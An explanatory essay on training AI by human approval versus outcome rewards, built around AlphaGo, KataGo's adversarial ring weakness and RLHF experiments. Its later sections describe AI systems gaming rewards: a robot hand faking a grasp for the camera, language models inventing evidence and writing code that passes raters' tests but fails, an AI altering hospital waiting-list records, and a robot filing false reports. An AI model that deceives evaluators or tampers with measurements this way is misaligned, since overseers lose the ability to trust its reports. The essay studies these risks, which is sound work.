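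Now suppose that one move in a thousand contains a trap that adds 10 to the expert's score, whatever the move is worth. A search of 100 moves usually includes no trap, and the chosen move is worth about 1.6 on average. A search of 1,000 moves has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a move with a trap then nearly always gets the highest score. Across all searches of 1,000 moves, the average value of the chosen move falls to just under 1. Searching more moves has made AlphaGo's play worse, even though the expert's errors are still independent of the moves' value.

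If all traps were the same size, a much longer search would find many of them and could choose the best, so the value would slowly recover. Heavy-tailed errors offer no such recovery. Their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so a longer search keeps finding rarer and larger overestimates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then under some technical conditions

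$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[V \mid V+X \ge t\right] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

A move chosen for an extremely high score is on average no better than a move chosen at random. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the move's expected true value rises without bound as its score rises.

The same paper examines the penalty that RLHF uses to keep a policy close to its starting model. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous average score by very rarely taking a vastly overrated action. The penalty hardly changes, because the policy otherwise behaves like the starting model.

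An expert who scores moves between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so the errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the four-move example shows that errors within those limits can still lead to a bad choice of move. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language and found that their scores were mostly close to normally distributed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed as well.

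The assumption that errors are independent of value is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems false in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes an example in which the search gains less even though the expert is more accurate. Suppose the expert judges very good and very bad moves perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on moves whose true value is between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the very highest scores will belong to overrated middling moves, because large errors are much more common than equally large true values. The chosen move will rarely be worth more than 1, however long the search runs. If the expert made errors of this size on every move, the chosen move's value would keep rising as the search got longer.

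A reply to that essay argues that real measures usually fail in a different way. People adopt a measure because it works in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it may have no connection with the goal. This is closer to what happened with Move 37, where the experts' usual ways of judging a move were of little use.

### Asking more experts

An obvious response is to ask several experts and average their scores. This works for errors that are peculiar to each expert, such as a lapse of attention or a personal dislike of a certain opening. It does not work for errors that the experts share because they learned from the same games and teachers. With $m$ experts, the variance of the error in their average score is

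$$\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{m}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $m$ grows. In the search of 1,000 moves, one expert's choice was worth 2.29 and the best move 3.24. If the experts' errors were independent, a panel of 100 would choose a move worth 3.23 on average. If half of the error variance were shared, the same panel's choice would be worth 2.64 on average, and adding more experts could not raise that above 2.65.

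Go players learn young not to play shoulder hits on the fifth line, so experts share this error. Suppose experts' scores for the strange move in the invented example average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.10. About one expert in a hundred would then score it above 0.58, the blunder's score. The average score of 100 experts would have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it would almost never exceed 0.58, and the panel would reject the good move more consistently than a single expert would.

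*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A rule such as "mark down shoulder hits on the fifth line" fits that description, and a reward model could easily learn it and apply it in every game. Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. The Go example supports his premise about raters but is not evidence for or against that conclusion.

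A panel can reduce its shared error by including people who learned the game differently. Such people would have been hard to find in 2016, because the best Go players had all learned from human games.

### Scoring before and after the consequences

So far, the expert has scored each move as soon as AlphaGo played it. To do that well, the expert has to know which moves will eventually lead to a win. Leike and colleagues describe this as a case of the credit assignment problem, which is working out which actions were responsible for a result. They argue that when people rate the actions themselves, the system rarely becomes much better than humans, because its raters must already know roughly how to play well. When people judge only the outcome, the learning algorithm has to work out which actions produced it. Leike and colleagues don't present an experiment to test this argument.

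The expert could instead wait before scoring the move. After twenty more moves, some of the strange move's influence might be visible on the board, and the attractive blunder might look less attractive. After the game, the expert would know who won. The longer the expert waits, the more the score depends on what happened rather than on how the move looked, until it is close to an outcome reward.

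Judging a move in hindsight is also unreliable when the judgment rests on one game. In the invented example, the strange move still loses 40 games in 100, and the blunder wins 40. An expert who is swayed by a single result will often condemn the good move and praise the bad one. AlphaGo would have to play each move about 540 times before the gap between the strange move's 60% and the solid move's 54% reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. DeepMind could run that many games, since it trained AlphaGo's value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

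Farquhar and colleagues are wary of hindsight for a separate reason. In their method, the overseer must approve an action without seeing its consequences, because a system that is approved for visible results could learn to produce results that fool the overseer. AlphaGo could not do this, since the rules of Go determine who wins.

An expert's immediate score can also be more accurate than the program's own evaluation. In game four, experts considered AlphaGo's moves 79 to 87 poor, according to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their low scores would have been a sign of trouble while AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was still high.

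### AlphaGo Zero, trained without human moves

The closest real evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero. Its developers compared a program that learned from the results of its own games with one that learned from human moves. The comparison tests imitation rather than approval, but it shows what a system can gain when its training no longer follows human choices.

AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network, which started with random parameters. For each position, the network produced a probability for every move, $p$, and a prediction of the result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program then ran a search of 1,600 simulated lines of play, which took about 0.4 seconds. It used the number of times the search tried each move to calculate a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. These were usually better than $p$ because the search had looked ahead.

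The program used $\pi$ to choose its moves for both sides until the game ended and the rules determined the result, $z$. Training then adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The logarithmic term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 2%, but the search uses 30% of its tries on it. Training pushes the network's probability towards 30%, so the next search tries the move more often from the start. Over millions of games, this can turn a strange move into a standard one, as long as the positions that follow it tend to lead to wins.

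To avoid rejecting moves too early, DeepMind also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each self-play search, with a weight of one quarter. The search could then try a move that the network had given a very low probability, and drop it if it was bad. Game results also determined which network produced the training games. A new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

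After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that it was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

For the comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from an internet server, most of them between amateurs. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

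| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Stronger at first | Stronger within 24 hours |

The error is an average squared error, so lower is better, on a scale where calling every game even would give 0.25. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting which professional would win. It was also the stronger player, so judging the two networks by how often they agreed with professionals would have favored the weaker one.

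Human knowledge was most useful at the start, when the human-trained player was ahead. At three hours, AlphaGo Zero was chasing captures like a beginner, and at ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. An expert's scores would probably have saved it some time at that stage. Later, AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and then came to prefer variations that were new to professionals. An expert who scored by the standard sequences would then have begun to hold it back.

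The comparison probably exaggerates how badly a network trained on expert approval would play. The human-trained network learned mainly from amateurs, and experts can often judge moves they would not have found. That network also learned a little from the results of human games, so its training was not purely imitation.

The original AlphaGo provides a cleaner comparison. Silver and colleagues played its imitation network against a copy improved by self-play, without any search, and the copy won more than 80% of the games. But the imitation network was better at suggesting moves to the search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on game results concentrates on the single best one.

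### One low score for good and bad moves

A strange move by a program trained on game results may still be a bad one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every position. A program can win most of its games and still make mistakes that an exact solver would catch.

Farquhar and colleagues describe two explanations for a strategy that earns a high reward but makes no sense to people. It may be a good strategy that humans never discovered, or a bad one that the reward's designers failed to anticipate. They warn that people may not notice they are in this situation, let alone tell which explanation is right.

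An expert's low scores can also be accurate for strange moves as a group but wrong about each one. Suppose that one in five of a program's strange moves wins 60% of the time, and the other four win 30%. Together they win 36% of the time, so an expert who gives every strange move 0.35 is almost exactly right about the average. If the program played a good strange move and a bad one about 20 times each, the results would usually show which was better, but the expert would still score both 0.35.

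## When can a final result replace human judgement?

A final result can replace human judgement when people can define success in advance and a machine can measure it reliably. Go meets this requirement unusually well. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which programs such as KataGo train on, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that connects only to their stones. A computer can count this almost instantly, and the count doesn't depend on how the players reached the final position. Training on results can therefore reinforce moves like Move 37 even if no one understands them.

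People still supply some judgement, but they do so before training starts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list several rewards that come from a system's environment, including game results, program output and acceptance by a proof checker. They add that such rewards may depend on rules and reference answers that people wrote.

### What Go provides

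A final result can replace human judgement only if it captures what people want. In Go, winning is the whole aim, so a half-point win with ugly moves counts as much as any other win. The result also has to arrive soon, because training can't use it until it does. At 0.4 seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero finished a 200-move game in about 80 seconds.

One result is weak evidence about any single move, so the system must be able to try many times, as AlphaGo Zero did in its 4.9 million games. Failure must also be safe, since one side lost each of those games. The system must not be able to change the result except by doing the task. AlphaGo Zero could only place a stone or pass, and neither action altered how the computer counted points.

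How well a Go result resists tampering depends on the set-up rather than on the game. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how AI agents game their rewards, asks them to win chess or Go games from favourable positions. Besides playing moves, the agents can open files and send requests to other software. The designers therefore keep the Go engine and the reference moves outside the folder an agent can see, and disable shell commands and web browsing. They count a Go game as won only if the opponent resigns.

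Few other tasks meet all five conditions.

| Task | Does the result capture what people want? | Delay | Possible repeats | Harm from failure | Ways to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go | Yes | Minutes | Millions | None | None, if the program can only play |
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Usually seconds or minutes | Millions | None | Exploiting a bug in the checker |
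| Code with tests | Partly | Seconds or minutes | Millions | Little, on an isolated computer | Editing the tests |
| Medical trial | Mostly, if it measures survival | Months or years | Few | Patients may suffer or die | Leaving out inconvenient patients |
| Ten-year policy | People disagree | Ten years | Almost none | A whole population may suffer | Changing how officials count |

Code can be checked by its results almost as well as Go can, but tests only sample what a program does. If five tests check whether a program can sort lists, a program that just stores the five correct answers will pass them and fail on any other list. More tests make this trick harder, but they can't cover every list.

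A medical trial produces a meaningful result, but slowly. Suppose 54% of patients survive for five years on the standard drug and 60% on a new one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 1,060 patients in each group and five years to make this one comparison. They could measure blood pressure instead and get an answer within weeks, but then someone has to judge whether lower blood pressure will mean longer lives.

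People can disagree about whether a ten-year policy succeeded, and a country can't rerun the decade with a different policy. In the earlier Go example, AlphaGo had to play a move about 540 times to distinguish a 60% chance of winning from a 54% chance. Trying a ten-year policy 540 times would take a country 5,400 years. A simulation would be faster, but its results would be only as accurate as its model of the country.

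A clear result may also fail to show which decision caused it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a company making an expensive one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If the product fails, a worker who built one small component can't tell whether that component caused the failure. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails 63% of the time, but after a failure, the chance that any particular part was faulty is only 1.6%. A Go program faces the same uncertainty after a lost game, but it can play millions more games.

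### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker gives mathematics a result almost as clear-cut as the score in Go. To use the checker Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Training can give a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, however strange the proof looks to a human.

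This matters most when a proof uses ideas that are new to experts. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, along with a version that Lean could check. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof contained a completely new construction. Experts scoring each step by how promising it looked might have discouraged that construction, but Lean's check did not depend on their opinion.

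Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who forgets this could ask for a proof that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result. Lean would accept the proof, even though 3 − 5 is −2 in ordinary arithmetic.

Such slips matter more when an AI system searches for whatever it can prove. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open problems and accidentally make 20 of them trivial. If the system proves those 20 and five of the genuine problems, Lean will correctly accept all 25 proofs, but 80% will not solve the intended problem. Someone still has to read the statements, which is usually much easier than reading the proofs.

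A correctly written theorem can also leave open a question that mathematicians care about. In September 2026 OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem by publishing a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians also wanted to know whether this can happen without the force, and in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can. A checker can confirm both theorems, but people have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

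In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but called solving them a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A proof checker can't measure understanding. To reward the more illuminating of two valid proofs, developers would have to ask people which one taught them more, and that would again be training on human approval.

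Outside mathematics, writing the formal statement can be the hardest part. Wentworth imagines an AI offering a proof that a particular fridge is the best choice for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't verify the proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct. He also says that stating what he wants from software in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

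### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Even a correct score doesn't guarantee that a system learns to play well in every position. Training on results corrects mistakes only in positions that the system reaches. A program that trains against itself may rarely meet an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any other player, the attackers could only place stones or pass.

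The first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker surrounded a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the stones stay on the board, so the empty points around them did not count for KataGo. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

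The researchers trained a new attacker against the modified program, and it exploited a weakness that did not depend on passing. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This ring attack beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

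The attacker was so weak at Go that even amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The results show how far average performance can differ from performance against a particular opponent. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let $\pi$ be KataGo's policy and $\mu$ any opponent's policy. Then

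$$\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}[z \mid \pi,\mu] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[z \mid \pi,\pi] = 0$$

The right-hand side is KataGo's average result against itself when it plays both colours equally often, which must be 0 because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. The left-hand side is its average result against the opponent that does best against it. KataGo averaged about −0.95 against the ring attacker, so the left-hand side was at least that low.

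Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program is good at chess if it can beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. An average win rate can hide such a gap. If a program meets one kind of position in only one game per million and always loses from it, fixing the weakness will raise its win rate by at most one game in a million, but until then an opponent who can force that position will win every time.

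The ring attack is also the reverse of Move 37, where experts could not recognise a good move that AlphaGo had found. Amateurs can see a danger in the ring attack that KataGo misses, so their judgement would have been useful even though KataGo is far stronger overall.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This taught KataGo to resist the original attacker but not to protect rings in general. By May 2023, that attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

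*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. Another attacker found a different weakness, inducing KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a board position prevented it from recapturing.

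For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but new ones could still beat it. To human players, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to defend.

| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
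|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
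| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The win rates come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show that more search helps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions instead of 4,096.

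The third defence used a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo has a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a faulty way of judging whether a group is safe and never have to correct it.

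These experiments don't prove that every program trained on results has such a weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the newest KataGo network in the tests dates from May 2024. Still, Go has exact rules, a limited choice of moves and programs far stronger than any human. If Go programs still make simple mistakes despite a correct score and several defences, a high average score on a messier task is weak evidence that a system will do well in every case.

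### Judging whether consequences look good

For a task like the ten-year policy, no rule can score the outcome, so people have to judge it. In 2018 Christiano described a powerful AI that developers might plausibly build using such judgements, and explained why he thought it would be unsafe. The system searches over sequences of actions much as AlphaGo Zero does. One network predicts what the system's sensors will record after each sequence. A second network, a reward model trained on human scores, rates the actions together with the predicted recordings. People keep scoring the sequences that look most promising, and the system keeps searching for ones that would score higher.

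At first, people can reject a plan because they see what is wrong with its steps. Christiano argued that as the system improves, they will stop understanding the reasons for many of its actions and will only be able to judge whether the consequences look good. The reward then resembles an outcome reward, but it still depends on an evaluator judging a recording of the world.

Suppose a health service rewards an AI when a dashboard shows fewer patients waiting for surgery. The AI could arrange more operations, which requires surgeons, operating theatres and time. It could also change the records so that fewer patients count as waiting, which is far easier. Christiano expected such cases to be common, because there are far fewer constraints on what sensors show than on what the world is like.

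An evaluator who understood every action would notice the change to the records. Christiano thought this safeguard would fail once plans became complicated. For example, the AI could cooperate with an outside attacker who secretly corrupts a sensor. Because the search favours high-scoring plans, it would tend to find tampering that people miss.

People might instead reward the AI for keeping them in control, so they could correct mistakes later. Christiano doubted people could judge this either. They might feel in control while acting on false information, and they would also have to check whether the AI was carrying out their instructions faithfully.

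He treated the reward model's mistakes as a separate problem with a more promising solution. If the model gives a high score to a recording that people can see is bad, they can correct the score and retrain the model. This doesn't help when people also mistake the recording for a good one.

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Yudkowsky makes the related argument that a system can get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it. He adds that nobody knows of a test on a webcam's image that would guarantee that people outside its view are safe.

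Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, but agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people probably cannot build a reward function that they would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible. He was more hopeful about a reward function that becomes smarter alongside the system being trained. Whether such a function is possible depends partly on how well evaluators can check work they could not have produced.

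### Is checking easier than producing?

Drawing on experience in research and development, Christiano wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, who worked with him on the 2017 experiments, applies the same principle to AI alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If they are right, people could delegate much of that research to AI systems and check the results.

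Christiano's everyday examples are persuasive evidence that checking work can be easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. Investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that a program is useful without being able to write one. Christiano argued that delegation can work without perfect checks, as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

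Christiano gave these examples in reply to a mathematical counterexample from Wentworth. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano also answered the counterexample directly, saying that the person who asked for the program can reject any that is hard to check and ask for one that obviously stops. This works when a simple, checkable solution exists. It would have worked badly for Move 37, because a player limited to moves that a commentator could verify on the spot would have had to play something else.

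Wentworth's stronger argument is about problems that people don't notice. He says that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know what to look for. One reader of his essay reported the opposite experience, that researching popular products mostly turned up clever features. Neither measured how often each happens.

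He also argued that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people tend to outsource the jobs they can check and don't count the failures they never discover. Christiano suggested looking at fields where people later learn the truth. In computer security, someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by carrying out the attack. He had looked at contest entries that hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

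This supports a narrower claim than the one Christiano began with. Confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is often easy, but confirming that a program has no flaws is much harder. So an evaluator would need a capable assistant to find the flaws, which is part of the idea behind debate between AI systems.

Yudkowsky thinks people still won't be able to evaluate the plans of an AI much more capable than they are, because it considers options they haven't thought of and its plans act on a world they only partly understand. He argues that if someone can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than humans in that field. He compares the evaluator to a person in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, that person couldn't work out why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

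That person could still switch the machine on and feel the cold air, which would be a quick, cheap and easily repeated test. But it would not reveal that the refrigerant used in many twentieth-century machines damages the ozone layer, which scientists recognised only decades after the refrigerant was introduced. Yudkowsky's example is therefore most worrying for plans whose important effects arrive late or can't be undone.

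Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". His evidence comes mainly from work by people, who usually aren't searching for whatever will get past a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer accepts all good work and misses 10% of bad work. If one submission in ten is bad, about 1% of accepted work will be bad. Now suppose training has favoured work that looks good to the reviewer, and nine submissions in ten are bad. Then 47% of accepted work will be bad, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. If the flaws have also become harder to spot, the share will be higher.

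## What do AI systems learn from raters who cannot check their work?

AI systems learn to do whatever gets a good rating. When raters can recognise good work, the systems mostly learn to produce it. When raters can't, some experiments have found that systems become more convincing without becoming more correct, though the best-known of these experiments has a serious flaw.

In 2017, the first year of the method, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the same kind of human comparisons that taught Hopper its backflip. Raters saw the scene from only one camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared on a flat screen to be holding the ball.

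The system can learn this trick without any plan to deceive. Some of the hand's early, almost random movements happen to line it up with the ball from the camera's view, and raters prefer those clips because they look like progress. Training is likely to find the trick before it finds a real grasp, because the trick only requires positioning the hand correctly in two dimensions, while a grasp requires three and a well-timed grip. Once raters give the trick the highest rating, a real grasp earns no additional reward.

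OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This worked because the researchers had noticed the problem and knew what the raters were missing. OpenAI reported this as an anecdote, without saying how many raters the hand fooled or for how long.

### Measuring approval against the truth

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare how often a model was right with how often people thought it was.

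One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already settled the correct answers. The other task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

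The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small by 2024 standards. For the reading task, the researchers ran the training twice with different reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

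That rule resembles what people do. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two humans' verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and showed them answers from before and after training without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

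| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first reading run, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. In programming, approval and raters' errors rose by almost the same amount. With accuracy nearly flat, almost all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work.

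Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research journals, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one pair, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

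Programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's work even though they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the result. A few gullible people do not explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the run. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

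### Three minutes for fifteen minutes of reading

A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The raters had three minutes and, on average, used all of them. In that time they could search for the relevant paragraph or trust the argument they were shown.

The time limits applied only to the final test, so rushed raters did not teach the models to mislead. The verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit. But because the test was timed, the result shows only that training made wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers. Patient readers might have caught them, and such readers produced the answer key, so the task was well within human ability. Wen and colleagues did not try longer limits or compare raters of different skill.

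They defend the time limits as realistic, since developers often collect ratings from anonymous users who spend a minute or so on each. The experiment is therefore informative about how companies gather approval, but less so about cases like Move 37, where more time might not have given the experts what they lacked.

### What the reward model was not shown

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) made a more damaging criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, and noticed that their copy of the reading model chose the same letter for almost every question. In the code, they found two reasons why it could not learn to do better.

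The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story. The critics estimated, by asking GPT-4o, that in 86–88% of cases this was not enough to settle the answer. A model in that position can do little to raise its reward except guess and then argue well.

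The critics reran the training but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model on the reading task and did not repeat the test with human raters. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises could still be growing more persuasive, and only human raters could show whether this happened. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused people.

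The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because it stood in for real raters, who have no time to check a long article against every answer. But the paper had not mentioned this choice and had described its training as standard, so the critics' argument is stronger on this point. The result on the reading task is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

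The evidence better supports a narrower claim. Training can teach a system to persuade if it has no way of finding the right answer and its reward comes from a judge who cannot check. The same kind of training teaches the system to answer correctly when it can find the right answer and the judge has the story. Neither experiment covers the situation Move 37 represents, in which the system can find the right answer but the judge can't recognise it.

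### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in theory what happens when raters have incomplete information. The raters in its model are consistent and make no careless mistakes beyond the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model allows. But they compare what they believe happened, based on partial observations.

Let $G$ be the true value of what a system does and $\hat G$ the value a rater infers from what is visible. Write $E^{+}$ for the average amount by which raters overestimate the work and $E^{-}$ for the average amount by which they underestimate it, counting each as zero when the error goes the other way. Then

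$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G] = \mathbb{E}[G] + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

RLHF increases the left-hand side of the equation. If it settles on a policy that raters value more highly than the best policy, but whose true value is lower, then raters must overestimate that policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the system makes its results look better than they are. They call the second overjustification, in which the system spends effort on making a good impression and makes the work itself worse.

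For example, a robot might find a faulty valve while servicing a boiler. The owner is out and will see only the robot's report. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the robot does | True value | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the valve and says so in one line | 10 | 7 |
| Replaces the valve and spends an hour documenting it | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves the valve and reports no faults | 4 | 9 |

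The plain repair is best, but the owner rates it lower because they can't tell whether the robot did it properly. Training on the owner's estimates produces deceptive inflation because it favours the false report, which the owner overrates by 5.

Suppose the owner installs a gauge that exposes a bad valve, so the false report gets no reward. Training then favours spending an hour on documentation, which is worth 2 less than the plain repair but removes the owner's underestimate of 3. This overjustification is easy to overlook because the boiler works and the owner is pleased.

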